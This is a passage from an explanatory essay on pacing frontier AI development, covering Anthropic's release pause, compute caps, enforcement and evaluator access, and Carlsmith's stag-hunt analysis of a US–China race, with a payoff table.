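Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The pause could prevent harm by criminals, but it does little to slow capability growth if Anthropic keeps using the models in its own research. It could also slow correction, because ordinary users can't report flaws in a model they don't have. Fist and Khan add that long gaps between internal use and public release could leave one company with much more powerful AI than everyone else.

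### Limits on computing power

Amodei also wants governments to be able to block the training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Lifland agrees that governments should have this power, since he doesn't trust companies to weigh the risks fairly. But he thinks contested judgements are unavoidable because nobody yet knows how to assess the risks well. METR and Anthropic couldn't agree on whether Anthropic's progress had doubled, and a model's safety is much harder to measure.

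Lifland prefers compute caps, which limit the computing power companies can use for AI research and development. An inspector could probably count chips more easily than judge whether a model is safe. A cap would also limit how much research a company's AI workers could do, even if the company made each of them more productive.

A cap on all AI research would slow correction too, because automated safety researchers need chips for their experiments. The cap could still help, as in the worked example where both speeds halved, if people do much of the correcting at their own pace.

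Exempting safety research would avoid this problem, but companies would then have an incentive to describe capability research as safety research. Anthropic's 14-day rule has the same weakness, since the company itself decides what counts as safety research. In a later essay on restraining AI development, Carlsmith argues that a slowdown has to allow the alignment research it is meant to give more time.

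Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries more about enforcement. He supports Amodei's proposals for risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, but he doesn't see how a law could stop a company from writing a risk report that satisfies the rules without being honest. He also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Without that access, evaluators would struggle to tell whether a company was keeping to a waiting period or a cap.

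Mowshowitz's deeper objection is that Amodei asserts but doesn't show that careful companies can make the risks very small. If they can't, better testing and a few more months won't be enough.

Lifland also doubts that people are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence, even if AI speeds up the research. He thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. If the negotiations failed and China raced ahead, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

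The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, by Lifland and others, suggests that domestic regulation may have to come before an international agreement. It defines pacing as controlling when AI above a given capability appears in a country or in the world. This definition would allow a much longer delay than Amodei has in mind.

Belrose's warning about overhang matters much more for a ten-year slowdown than for a 60-day wait. If a ten-year agreement covered AI research but not chips, companies could end up with hardware that has 16 times the performance per dollar. The agreement would have to limit the supply of chips too, or let capability rise gradually as the agreement ended.

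### Rivals that keep going

Belrose doubted that governments would agree to a worldwide pause, because each would gain so much by refusing or cheating. If only some countries paused, the researchers who cared least about safety would take jobs with companies elsewhere, and other governments would invest more to try to get ahead. Belrose feared that a world government strong enough to prevent this could become a permanent tyranny, and so opposed even a pause that everyone joined.

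Some opponents of Amodei's plan have similar worries about national regulators. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who objects that Amodei explains how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could shut it down. Le Pogam also expects large companies to write the rules in ways that keep smaller competitors out. These concerns are a good reason to limit what regulators can decide and to publish the reasoning behind their decisions, but a weaker reason to leave those decisions to the same large companies.

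Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, so at least one of Anthropic's main competitors was not visibly slowing down. According to WPXI, Amodei said that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He therefore considers a six-week delay substantial.

Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead", meaning that a developer that is ahead uses its lead to work on safety instead of getting further ahead. The developer needs nobody else's agreement, but can do this only while its lead lasts. By Amodei's figures, if the United States slowed down, Chinese companies would catch up within a year unless it slowed them as well, which he wants to do by restricting chip exports. Mowshowitz thinks the US lead is longer than Amodei says, because China would have to push the frontier forward itself once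 it caught up.

Häggström thinks none of this excuses continuing. In his view, a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or prevent that, whatever its competitors do. Carlsmith also considers what would happen if a company dropped out of the race. It could spend more on safety research and publish the results for everyone, but the companies that stayed in would still pose the danger.

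Carlsmith argues that countries may not be bound to race to build AI, because a country that races alone can still cause a catastrophe that destroys it. People often assume that racing is unavoidable because they see it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing, whatever the other does. In his example, two countries are racing to build superintelligence. The chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

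To compare the choices, suppose you value extinction at 0 and a surviving world at 100 if your country leads it, 50 if the rival leads it, and 75 if neither rushed. Suppose also that if both rush, each is equally likely to finish first. These invented values give the following expected results for your country.

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Your country holds back | 67.5 | 20 |
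| Your country rushes | 50 | 35 |

Each country does best to rush if its rival rushes and to hold back if its rival holds back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they expect the other to leave. An agreement to hold back is easier to keep here because neither side gains by breaking it while the other keeps it.

The result depends on how much the two sides fear each other. If a country values a world led by its rival at less than about 11, it should rush even when the rival holds back, and the situation becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The result also depends on whether both governments believe AI could cause extinction. Carlsmith warns that leaders who don't believe this may rush regardless and see no reason to agree to a slowdown.

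Expectations can decide the outcome of a stag hunt. If American leaders assume that China will race whatever the United States does, they will race too, and China's leaders will have good reason to race as well. Each side can make restraint more likely by showing that it is willing to slow down, but only if the other side can verify this. A promise to delay a training run gives little reassurance to a rival government that can't see when the run begins.
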